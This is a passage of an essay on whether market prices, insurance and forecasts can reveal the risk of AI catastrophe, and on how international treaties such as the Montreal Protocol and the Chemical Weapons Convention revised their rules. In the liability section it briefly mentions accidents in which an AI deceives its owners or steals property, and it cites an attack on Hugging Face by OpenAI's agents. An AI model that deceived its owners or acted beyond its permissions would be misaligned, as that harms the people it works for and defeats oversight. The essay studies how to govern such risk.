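In Hayek's example of tin, the price gathers scattered knowledge because people trade on what they know. For a price to do the same with the risk of a disaster, three conditions have to hold:

1. Someone who learns that the risk is higher or lower than the price implies can profit by trading.
2. Those who bet wrong pay.
3. The event resolves, meaning that at some point everyone can see whether it happened.

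A factory fire meets all three conditions, but human extinction meets none. Suppose an exchange sells a share that pays \$1 if AI kills everyone by 2050. Even a buyer certain of this outcome would pay nothing, because she could never spend the dollar. A seller would accept any price above zero, because he would never have to pay. The price would be close to zero whether traders thought the chance was 0.1 percent or 50 percent.

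A trader can still profit before the disaster if others come to share her fears and prices move. But she is then betting on opinion, and no final settlement will correct the price if that opinion is wrong.

Even ordinary prices leave some knowledge out. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could profit from gathering it, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices could not reflect it. In their model, prices only partly reflect what informed traders know, which leaves enough profit to pay for research.

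If it costs \$5 million to find out whether a laboratory's safeguards work, an investor will do it only if she expects to make more than that by trading on the answer. She might if the likely failure would lead to a lawsuit or a recall. But if it would cause extinction, she can profit only if other investors come to agree with her before it happens, so fewer investors will pay for the research.

### What interest rates can reveal

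Bonds seem to avoid this problem, because nobody has to collect a payment after the disaster. People who expect the world to end have less reason to save, and if enough of them stop saving, borrowers have to offer higher interest. The standard formula is

$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g.$$

Here $r$ is the real (after-inflation) interest rate, $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ is the yearly chance that everyone dies, and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If $\rho$ and $g$ are both 1 percent and $\gamma$ is 1, the real rate is 2 percent with no extinction risk. A 2 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise it to about 4 percent.

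In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this reasoning to argue that real interest rates can help forecast AI. If AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, the formula would give a real rate of 31 percent. In an earlier online version, they noted that the 30-year real rate in the United States was only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and that Britain had sold a 50-year bond in 2021 at −2.4 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong, in which case anyone could profit by betting that rates would rise.

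They found almost no evidence on how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction. Their best evidence was about individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people who expect to die sooner save less, but applying it to the world's bond markets is a large extrapolation.

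The formula also shows how hard it would be to detect a moderate risk in interest rates. A 10 percent chance of extinction spread evenly over thirty years adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the interest rate. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that many estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about 1 point since 2020. They found that news about government deficits, AI or monetary policy mostly couldn't explain the rise. Economists couldn't pick out a 0.35-point effect within a rise about three times as large that they don't understand.

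Uncertainty about future income can also hide the signal, because it leads people to save more. Allowing for this in the formula subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2$ times the variance of growth from the interest rate. If $\gamma = 2$ and yearly growth has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, the rate falls by about 1 percentage point, which would cancel out the effect of a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Disasters that people expect to survive probably lower rates as well, since people save to prepare for them.

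A high rate would also be ambiguous, because the prospect of either a boom or extinction can raise it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there are different kinds of economic growth, and Chow and colleagues accept that some might not affect rates. If AI kept creating new goods that people badly wanted, for example, richer people would still value an extra dollar and would still save, though extinction risk would raise rates even then.

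### How bonds moved when new models came out

Changes in interest rates may be easier to interpret than their level. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If the releases made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, bond yields (the interest rates implied by bond prices) should have risen.

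Yields fell instead, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases that coincided with forecasters on the website Metaculus moving their expected date for general AI closer. Yields didn't change significantly around the other 13. Falls this large were rare within fifteen trading days of randomly chosen dates, though the evidence was weaker over thirty.

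The first version of the paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), concluded that investors had become less optimistic about growth, less worried about extinction, or both. In the current version's simplest model, an average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome here means extinction or such abundance that money stops mattering.

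The second reading is hard to believe because it implies that 30 releases lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction by a total of 2.9 percentage points. Unless other news kept pushing that estimate back up, it must have started at 2.9 percent or more in 2022, which amounts to a nearly 60 percent chance over thirty years. Andrews and Farboodi also have direct evidence that fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation. An ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond that mature on the same day would be equally worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk alone wouldn't change the ratio of their prices, but the ratio did change for longer-dated bonds.

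Economists have proposed at least three other explanations. In Caleb Maresca's model (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026), AI automates most human labour and raises growth from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains could go to people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI makes wealthy households richer and they save much of the gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest that AI may make American government debt safer by improving the government's finances. Andrews and Farboodi see little support for this last explanation, because the cost of insuring against a US default barely moved around the releases.

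The type of model seems to matter too. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. Investors evidently react to AI, but the same movement in yields could mean that they expect AI to disappoint, to enrich only a few people, or to rescue the US government's finances. A government therefore couldn't infer the risk of catastrophe from these movements.

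### Insurance when the company can't pay

An insurer has to set a price for a particular danger, so premiums could reveal more about that danger than bond yields do. This works only if the insured company expects to pay for the harm it causes, and Goldstein and Salib rely on lawsuits to create that expectation.

In 1986, the legal economist Steven Shavell described the main obstacle as the *judgment-proof problem*. A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI company has \$10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing \$100 billion of damage. The expected harm is \$100 million, but the company's own expected loss is only \$10 million. The company therefore wouldn't spend \$30 million to remove the risk, even though doing so would bring society a net benefit of \$70 million. It also wouldn't buy full insurance, because most of the premium would pay for losses that would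 otherwise fall on the victims.

The nuclear industry has had this problem since the 1950s. In both the United States and Japan, the public bears the risk of the largest losses, and no insurance premium reflects it. American law limits what the industry must pay for one accident to about \$16 billion. The plant's own insurance covers the first \$500 million, and the operators of all the country's large reactors share the rest. Japan set no limit on an operator's liability, but after the Fukushima accident in 2011, the operator couldn't compensate victims without government money, and the state took control of it the next year. The government later estimated the total cost of the accident at 21.5 trillion yen, or nearly \$190 billion at the time.

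Insurers have become less willing to cover AI under general policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their cover, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. From January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered forms that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An executive at the broker Aon said insurers could handle a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not one AI failure that caused ten thousand losses at once.

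Other insurers have started to sell AI-specific cover. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by chatbots that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched the same year with a safety standard that businesses must meet before it arranges insurance for their AI agents. ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, announced a policy of this kind in February 2026. These premiums could reflect useful knowledge about common failures, such as a customer-service agent promising refunds it shouldn't. They reflect almost nothing about the risk of catastrophe, because every policy caps its payout far below what a catastrophe would cost.

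### The World Bank's pandemic bond

Investors in a catastrophe bond hand over their money in advance, which guarantees payment if they lose. They lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens, and otherwise get it back with interest. In 2017 the World Bank sold \$320 million of these bonds to finance its response to epidemics in poor countries. The riskier ones paid about 11 percentage points above the interbank lending rate. Investors would hardly have accepted this if they had thought the yearly chance of losing everything was much above 11 percent, so the price put a rough ceiling on one kind of pandemic risk.

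But the bonds paid only if an outbreak met the conditions of a formula. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because the formula required at least 20 deaths in a second country. For COVID-19, the formula required a wait of twelve weeks and then evidence that cases were still growing fast enough. The bonds and some related contracts paid about \$196 million for 64 countries to share in April 2020, more than a month after the World Health Organization had called the outbreak a pandemic. The World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

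An AI version would face the same difficulty, but worse, because nobody knows what to measure. Investors can already buy bonds that cover large cyberattacks, first sold by the insurer Beazley in 2023, and AI agents might cause a loss that triggers one. The price of such a bond would reflect the risk of severe disruption to computer networks. To cover other AI disasters, someone would have to write a payout formula before they had happened, and investors would then focus their research on predicting what would trigger the formula.

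### Forecasting a question that can't resolve

Even forecasting tournaments that involve no money need a known outcome to score forecasts against. If a website scores forecasts of extinction only when people survive, forecasters score best by giving a probability of zero, whatever they believe. Low forecasts on such questions are therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get around this in its 2022 tournament with *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to be honest and well informed, the easiest way to predict their answer is to work out the truth. But forecasters can also score well by repeating a prejudice that everyone shares. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the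 median AI expert put it at 3 percent. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2 and 12 percent.

The tournament paid people to persuade one another, yet the two groups' forecasts stayed far apart. In a second project in 2023, the institute had eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who weren't spend weeks discussing their disagreement. Afterwards, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. The tournament's forecasts are old for such a fast-moving field, since it finished before ChatGPT came out.

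Another approach is to ask people about nearer events and give more weight to those who predict them well. When the institute checked the questions that had resolved by 2025, both groups had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. But people's accuracy on those questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought extinction was, so nobody could use the results to decide whose extinction estimates to trust.

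People can bet on human extinction if the pessimist is paid first. In 2017 Bryan Caplan, who had warned of lasting totalitarianism, paid \$100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky will owe him \$200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. If we ignore any preference for having money sooner, Yudkowsky gains on average only if the chance of extinction by then is above 50 percent. An ordinary loan due in 2030 would have been the same bet at better odds, so interest rates should reflect such fears if enough people hold them. But a pessimist who has no use for extra cash now gains nothing from the bet, and most lenders want collateral.

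### Mortgage securities before 2008

The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Investors in American mortgage securities were risking their own money on an outcome that was certain to become known, and they still misjudged the risk of extreme losses.

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated how much a pool of subprime mortgages would lose under five paths for house prices. In their main scenario, prices kept rising, but more slowly, and the pool lost 5.6 percent. In the scenario they labelled "meltdown", prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years and the pool lost 17.1 percent. They gave that scenario a probability of 5 percent. Prices then fell by about a quarter nationwide. The analysts understood that falling prices would cause large losses, but they underestimated how likely a fall was and how far prices could drop.

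Investors also mistakenly accepted nearly the same return on bonds that default at random and bonds that default only in a severe depression, because the credit ratings were the same, according to a 2009 paper by the economists Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford. Even if both kinds have a 1 percent chance of default, the second should be cheaper, because it fails when its owner most needs the money.

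Some traders did recognise the risk, and John Paulson's hedge funds made about \$15 billion in 2007 by betting against subprime mortgages. But until 2006 investors had no index through which they could easily make that bet, and those who bet early had to pay premiums for years while appearing to be wrong. Some of the losers also didn't bear their full losses. The insurer AIG couldn't honour the protection it had sold on mortgage securities, and the US government committed up to \$182 billion to keep it from failing. If the government will rescue a company after a disaster, the company has good reason to sell protection too cheaply.

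Markets sometimes account for the risk of rare disasters. Catastrophe bonds for hurricanes usually pay investors well over the losses that modellers expect, and insurance prices tend to jump after a bad storm. But markets seem to underprice dangers that nobody has experienced recently, so they may also underprice AI catastrophe, which has never happened.

### Whether an authority would know these risks better

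The failure of markets in 2008 isn't evidence that a regulator would have done better, because public officials judged mortgages no better than markets did. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the problems in the subprime market seemed likely to be contained. The common rules on bank capital had also encouraged banks to hold mortgage securities.

The knowledge objection assumes that people deciding separately use more knowledge than a central body can. This is probably true for common failures, which insurers will learn about faster than any ministry. The assumption has very little support for extinction, because no trader can profit from predicting it and markets therefore hold hardly any knowledge about it. A public authority can pay for research that the investors in Grossman and Stiglitz's model would skip, and it can demand access to a laboratory's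 tests and internal messages, which outside investors don't get.

A global authority's estimates of extinction risk would be better researched than a market price, but the authority would have no better feedback than the market has. An overestimate might never be proved wrong, and after an extinction nobody would be left to dismiss an official for underestimating the risk.

Several proposals would combine the two. One is compulsory insurance, which deals with part of Shavell's problem by making a company pay a premium for harm it couldn't afford to repair. In the earlier example, an insurer that could see whether the company had adopted the \$30 million safety measure would charge at least \$100 million a year if it hadn't and much less if it had, so the company would adopt the measure. If the insurer couldn't tell, the premium would be the same either way, and the company might take even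 less care than it would without insurance. Evaluators inside the laboratories would therefore help insurers as much as regulators.

The industry could also share large losses, as American reactor operators do. Each operator must contribute after an accident at anyone's plant, so it has a reason to care how the others behave. AI laboratories that shared losses might watch one another more closely than an official could, but they would also have an excuse to compare plans and keep newcomers out. Neither arrangement could cover a loss of \$10 trillion, which is many times the capital of all the world's reinsurers.

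For harms too large for anyone to pay, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages after near misses. Let $q$ be the chance that a system causes an accident small enough to compensate, and $p$ the chance that it causes a catastrophe with loss $L$. If the company pays an extra

$$\frac{pL}{q}$$

after each small accident, its expected payment covers the catastrophe as well. With $q$ at 1 in 100, $p$ at 1 in a million and $L$ at \$10 trillion, the extra payment is \$1 billion. The company pays while it still exists and there are still courts to collect, so the proposal gets around the main reason that markets can't price extinction.

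Although Hanson scorns regulating the future, he suggested something similar in 2023. He would hold AI owners strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and multiply the damages for each feature of an accident that resembles an AI escaping control, such as deceiving its owners or stealing property. If each feature tripled the damages, an \$11 million award for an accident with three of them would become \$297 million. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might have had one or two of these features.

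These schemes still need someone to estimate the probability of catastrophe, $p$. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, Weil's extra payment is \$10 billion, and a judge has no good way to choose between the two estimates. Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, and the scheme would collect nothing if the first serious accident were itself the catastrophe. A public body could at least publish one estimate of $p$ for each class of system and make companies report accidents. Insurers could then compete to judge how much more careful one company is than another, a question they are better placed to answer.

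## International technology agreements that changed their rules

Any estimate of catastrophic risk that a public body publishes today will probably need correcting, and so will any rule based on it. Critics who cite Hayek expect a global rule to lock in early mistakes, because many governments must agree to change it and no rival jurisdiction is trying an alternative. Several technology treaties are old enough to test this. The ozone treaty is famous for adapting and the drug conventions for failing to, so such cases can't show how often treaties adapt, but they can suggest why some do and others don't.

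### The ozone treaty's modest start

The Montreal Protocol began as a fairly weak rule based on disputed science. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, make foam and clean circuit boards. Chemists had warned since 1974 that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. But nobody had proved the cause of the hole when governments signed the treaty on 16 September 1987. Rich countries promised to freeze their use of five CFCs, cut it by a fifth from 1993 and halve it from 1998. They also agreed to freeze their use of three halons, chemicals that put out fires.

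Under the 1987 text, which EUR-Lex reproduces, the 50 percent cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority of the parties voted to cancel it.

Better evidence came within weeks of the signing, when scientists who had flown instruments into the ozone hole announced measurements that tied it to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over populated northern countries. The parties met in London in June 1990 and agreed to end the use of CFCs in rich countries by 2000 and in developing countries by 2010, as the US Environmental Protection Agency recounts in *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the rich countries' date forward to 1996.

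They could act this quickly because the treaty separates adjustments from amendments. An *adjustment* changes the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers. It binds every party six months after formal notice, and no parliament has to approve it again. An *amendment* adds something new, such as another chemical, and binds only the countries that ratify it.

The London meeting both adjusted and amended the Montreal Protocol. The adjustments took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991. The amendment, which added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride, took more than two years. It took effect on 10 August 1992, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) noted that only the amendment needed approval.

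Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed in advance that others could outvote them on how fast to phase out a listed chemical, but not on which chemicals to list. A change to the phase-out schedule, called an adjustment, must be proposed six months ahead, and the parties must try to reach consensus before they vote. In 1987, an adjustment required two-thirds of the votes, from countries that accounted for at least half of total consumption, which gave the biggest users most of the power. The London amendment replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and other countries, according to UNEP's copy of the text.

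### Finding replacements for CFCs

The treaty also requires the parties to have experts assess the evidence at least every four years. One panel covers the science of ozone, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the technology and its costs. The third panel includes engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals, because they know which substitutes work. Some of them stand to gain from the panel's conclusions, but their employers often compete and can correct one another's claims.

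In 1987 nobody knew how to replace CFCs in many of their uses. An authority that had to choose the replacements would have faced the full knowledge problem. The Montreal Protocol instead made CFCs scarce and left firms to find alternatives, so its negotiators didn't need to foresee them. The Canadian company Northern Telecom, for example, found ways to make circuit boards that didn't need cleaning with CFCs, and reported that it saved money.

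The Montreal Protocol still needed a way to handle uses that nobody could replace in time. Since 1992, a country has been able to apply for an exemption if a use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for society, and has no feasible alternative. This allowed asthma inhalers to keep using CFCs for years. A similar exemption for methyl bromide, a pesticide, was easier to exploit. For 2005, the year rich countries were supposed to stop using it, the United States obtained permission to use more than a third of its 1991 amount, partly for California's strawberry growers. Exemptions bring back case-by-case decisions and the lobbying that comes with them.

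Industry's interests helped a great deal. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the substitutes at higher prices. American producers also preferred a global limit to a national one that spared their European competitors, much as cartel theory would predict. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. Twenty days later, after the NASA panel's report, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its financial interests hadn't changed in between, so the evidence probably mattered too.

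### A mistake in the first solution, and a factory that cheated

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one of the main substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, don't harm ozone, but many of them trap over a thousand times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In June 2009 Guus Velders and colleagues, one of whom worked for DuPont, projected that by 2050 HFC emissions could have 9 to 19 percent of the climate effect of carbon dioxide emissions. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol that year. Governments didn't agree until October 2016, when they adopted the Kigali Amendment, which took effect in 2019. Rich countries must cut their use of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries have about a decade longer.

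The Kigali Amendment partly supports the knowledge objection. Regulators had encouraged a substitute without dealing with its effects on the climate. They took about ten years to correct this, but they did correct it, and by then chemical companies had a newer generation of refrigerants to sell.

The treaty also survived serious cheating. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012, although all reported production had ended by 2010. They estimated that emissions were an extra 13,000 tonnes a year. Investigators from an environmental group then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. China stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global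 emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

Enforcement worked within about a year of the first report, but the cheating had gone on for around five years before anyone published evidence of it. Scientists also had too few stations to locate the rest of the extra emissions.

### An export control that caught the wrong people

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries to control exports of weapons and of technology with military uses. In December 2013 its members extended the controls to tools for *intrusion software*, which gets past a computer's defences to take data or run someone else's instructions. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security they hadn't meant to control the exploits security researchers use.

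The Wassenaar Arrangement's wording on intrusion software covered much more than its drafters intended. In July 2014, Bratus, Locasto and Shubina warned in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* that the control first defined intrusion software broadly and then restricted the tools and knowledge for making it. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the program's maker. If the maker is abroad, that could be an export. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal difficulties.

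Each member has to put Wassenaar's controls into its own law, which limited the damage. The European Union did so quickly. The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015 and received what the Export Compliance Training Institute calls a deluge of comments, many from people who feared the rule would discourage research. The department dropped the proposal within months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015), and the United States asked the other members to change the text.

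The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement made only small changes to its export controls on surveillance tools in 2016. In December 2017, after American officials brought security specialists into the talks, the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to attacks (Lawfare, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, reported that the change would also help efforts to shut down networks of hijacked computers. The United States did not adopt its own version of the controls until 2021.

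The negotiators lacked local knowledge of how researchers work, as Hayek's followers would expect. They gained it when those affected complained, and the complaints were effective because some of the world's richest companies were among those complaining. The United States, which hadn't yet adopted the rule, led the effort to change it. If a global authority had made the rule binding on everyone immediately, American researchers would have been subject to it while they argued against it.

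### New nerve agents on an old list

The Chemical Weapons Convention has lists, called schedules, of chemicals that its members must declare and open to inspection. The schedules stayed the same from 1997, when the treaty took effect, until 2020. For much of that time, chemists had been reading about "novichoks", nerve agents that the Soviet Union had reportedly developed. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts that the treaty's scientific advisers considered novichoks in 2011 but could not verify the published structures.

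On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Laboratories working for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed what the substance was. In October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to the convention's strictest schedule.

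Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a full amendment fails if a single country votes against it at the amendment conference, but the schedules of controlled chemicals are easier to change. The OPCW's director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposed change, and its Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If no country objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after notice of the approval. If a country objects, the next conference of all the members decides, by a two-thirds vote if they can't reach consensus.

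The Council recommended the change in January 2019. Russia, which Britain had accused of the attack, objected in April, and Burundi objected to the Council's rejection of a rival Russian proposal. Russia's objection delayed the decision by more than seven months but couldn't block it. Russia changed its position after the other members accepted a revised version of its proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The members adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

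That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Kelle notes that the substance was on none of the schedules, although its structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals. The schedules were out of date within three months, even though the procedure for updating them was fairly quick. But the treaty's general ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons already covered both poisons, so the delay affected declarations and inspections more than it affected whether the poisonings were legal. Similarly, the 1963 test ban has needed no revision because it covers nuclear explosions in the atmosphere whatever the bomb's design.

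### Cannabis in the strictest category

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs placed cannabis alongside heroin in Schedule IV, which is for especially harmful drugs with no substantial medical benefit to offset the harm. UN Geneva's *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, no longer considered risky narcotic* (2020) reports that cannabis stayed there for 59 years.

The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can change the schedules for every country in the convention by a simple majority of its 53 members, without ratification, so the voting rule was not the obstacle to rescheduling cannabis. But the commission acts on recommendations from the World Health Organization (WHO), and the convention doesn't require regular reviews. The WHO's experts didn't complete a full review of the drug until 2018, 33 years after American regulators approved a medicine made from synthetic THC, the main active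 component of cannabis.

Governments then took nearly two more years to vote on the result. According to Health Policy Watch, they postponed the decision in 2019 partly because of objections from the United States and others. They postponed it again in March 2020. On 2 December 2020 the commission removed cannabis from Schedule IV by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. It rejected most of the WHO's other recommendations. UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020) records that a proposal to exempt preparations that are mostly cannabidiol, which doesn't make people high, lost by 43 votes to 6. Cannabis remains in Schedule I, so the convention still restricts it heavily.

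The same commission can tighten rules quickly. Carfentanil, an extremely strong opioid, began killing large numbers of drug users in Ohio in the summer of 2016, and the commission put it in the strictest schedule in March 2018. Officials get little credit for relaxing a drug rule and risk blame if something goes wrong.

The UN drug convention's treatment of cannabis is the best case for the knowledge objection, because a worldwide rule kept an early and poorly supported judgement in force for decades and made medical research harder. But the convention couldn't stop countries from trying other policies. Uruguay legalised recreational cannabis in 2013 and Canada did so in 2018. The UN's drug control board said that this broke the treaty, but no one punished either country. A global authority that could enforce its rules would have prevented those experiments.

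### An ocean treaty with two speeds

The London Protocol governs the dumping of waste at sea. In July 2012 an American businessman and a Canadian company spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off British Columbia, hoping to feed plankton that would help salmon and absorb carbon dioxide. Journalists and environmental groups exposed the project that October. A year later the treaty's members adopted an amendment that would ban such ocean fertilisation except for genuine research, and would let them extend the rules to other ways of altering the sea to affect the climate.

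The amendment has still not taken effect. Two-thirds of the 55 members, or 37, have to accept it. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025) counted six acceptances in January 2025, and *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (Dixon, 2025) counted nine that November. If three more countries accept it each year, it will take effect around 2035.

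While the amendment awaits ratification, companies now want to sell carbon credits for newer methods it doesn't yet cover, such as adding alkaline minerals to seawater. Dixon reports that the members are debating whether they can legally amend an amendment that isn't in force. In October 2026 they adopted frameworks for assessing research into three methods, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). Governments can use these to judge proposals, but the binding system can't take effect until more members ratify the amendment.

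In September 2005, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published a report on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground. The London Protocol didn't allow storage beneath the seabed at the time. Its members voted to permit it on 2 November 2006, and the change took effect 100 days later, on 10 February 2007, according to the International Maritime Organization's *New international rules to allow storage of carbon dioxide* (2007). The change was quick because the list of permitted materials is in an annex, which members can amend by a two-thirds vote at a meeting. The amendment then binds every member that doesn't formally opt out. In 2009, members decided to let countries export carbon dioxide for storage, but this required changing one of the treaty's articles. Sixteen years later, only 15 countries had accepted that change.

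### How long each change took

| Change | Time from new evidence to changed rule | Who supplied the evidence | Vote needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster end to CFCs | 3 years (1988–1991) | Atmospheric scientists, in a panel led by NASA | Two-thirds, with half of consumption |
| Limits on HFCs | 9½ years (2009–2019) | Scientists from government and industry | Consensus or two-thirds, then ratification |
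| Exemptions for security research | 3½ years (2014–2017) | Researchers and companies | Consensus of all members |
| Novichoks added to the schedules | 2¼ years (2018–2020) | Britain and the OPCW's laboratories | No objection, or else two-thirds |
| Cannabis out of Schedule IV | About 35 years (1985–2020) | Medical regulators, then the WHO | Simple majority of 53 countries |
| Carbon storage under the seabed | 1½ years (2005–2007) | The IPCC | Two-thirds at a meeting |
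| Ban on ocean fertilisation | Over 14 years, and unfinished | Journalists and environmental groups | Ratification by two-thirds of members |

How long each change took depends on when the evidence became good enough. The novichok change took twelve years if counted from 2008, when a Soviet chemist published structures for the agents. The cannabis change took less than two years if counted from the WHO's recommendation.

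The difficulty of the vote explains little about how long a rule change took. The cannabis change needed the smallest majority but took the longest of the completed changes, while the Wassenaar change needed everyone's consent and took three and a half years. Ratification seems to matter more, because dozens of governments must find time for a subject that few voters care about. It also helps if someone has a duty to look for new evidence, or a strong enough interest to keep complaining.

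The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence against the knowledge objection than its reputation suggests. Nearly all of its revisions made the rules stricter, whereas Hayek's followers worry mostly about rules that are too strict and never get relaxed. Three of the changes in the table relaxed a rule. Two of these took less than four years, and both had backing from industries or governments that wanted to do what the rule prohibited. Patients who might have benefited from research on cannabis were much less organised. People who would benefit from AI models that nobody has built would be similarly unorganised, though the companies that wanted to build those models would not be.

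### Planned adaptation and experimentalist governance

Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term *planned adaptation* in a 2010 article on American regulation to describe programmes in which officials commit in advance to reconsider a rule and to gather the information they will need. They found few programmes that did both. The ozone treaty does both, through regular assessments and a procedure for acting on them, while the drug convention does neither.

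A commitment to review a rule doesn't guarantee that the review will happen. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, but the agency has often finished late, sometimes only after a lawsuit. Reviews also make rules less predictable. A company may hesitate to spend \$1 billion on equipment that meets today's limit if officials could change the limit before the equipment has paid for itself. Hayek wanted people to know the law beforehand, and planned adaptation deliberately gives up some of that predictability.

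*Experimentalist governance* relies more on the people who carry out the rules. In a 2014 article, Gráinne de Búrca, Robert Keohane and Charles Sabel described how it works internationally. Governments and other participants agree on a broad problem and open-ended goals, and local bodies pursue the goals in their own ways. They report their results, compare them with one another's and revise the goals and methods. A penalty for refusing to take part can keep everyone involved. In the ozone treaty, one of the article's examples, the penalty was restricted trade with non-members. If this works, a global agreement preserves many of the experiments that critics expect it to abolish.

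The approach works only if participants share a goal and report their failures honestly. Governments and companies had little reason to hide which solvent cleaned a circuit board, but an AI laboratory's methods are worth billions of dollars, and the American and Chinese governments regard some of them as military secrets. Critics also point out that such a network is hard to hold responsible, since the people who revise its rules may be specialists unknown to voters. As with rival national AI laws, comparing results teaches little about rare disasters.

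### Whether any of these speeds is fast enough for AI

Delay was less dangerous for ozone than it would be for AI. A tonne of CFC-11 did about as much damage in 1995 as in 1987, so the 1987 cuts would still have given the intended protection if the parties had failed to agree in London. A fixed compute cap protects people less each year as training becomes more efficient.

Slow revision would therefore force the drafters to start with a stricter cap. Let $D$ be the amount of training compute that is dangerous with today's methods, and suppose efficiency triples each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. If changing the cap takes $t$ years, it can keep dangerous models out in the meantime only if

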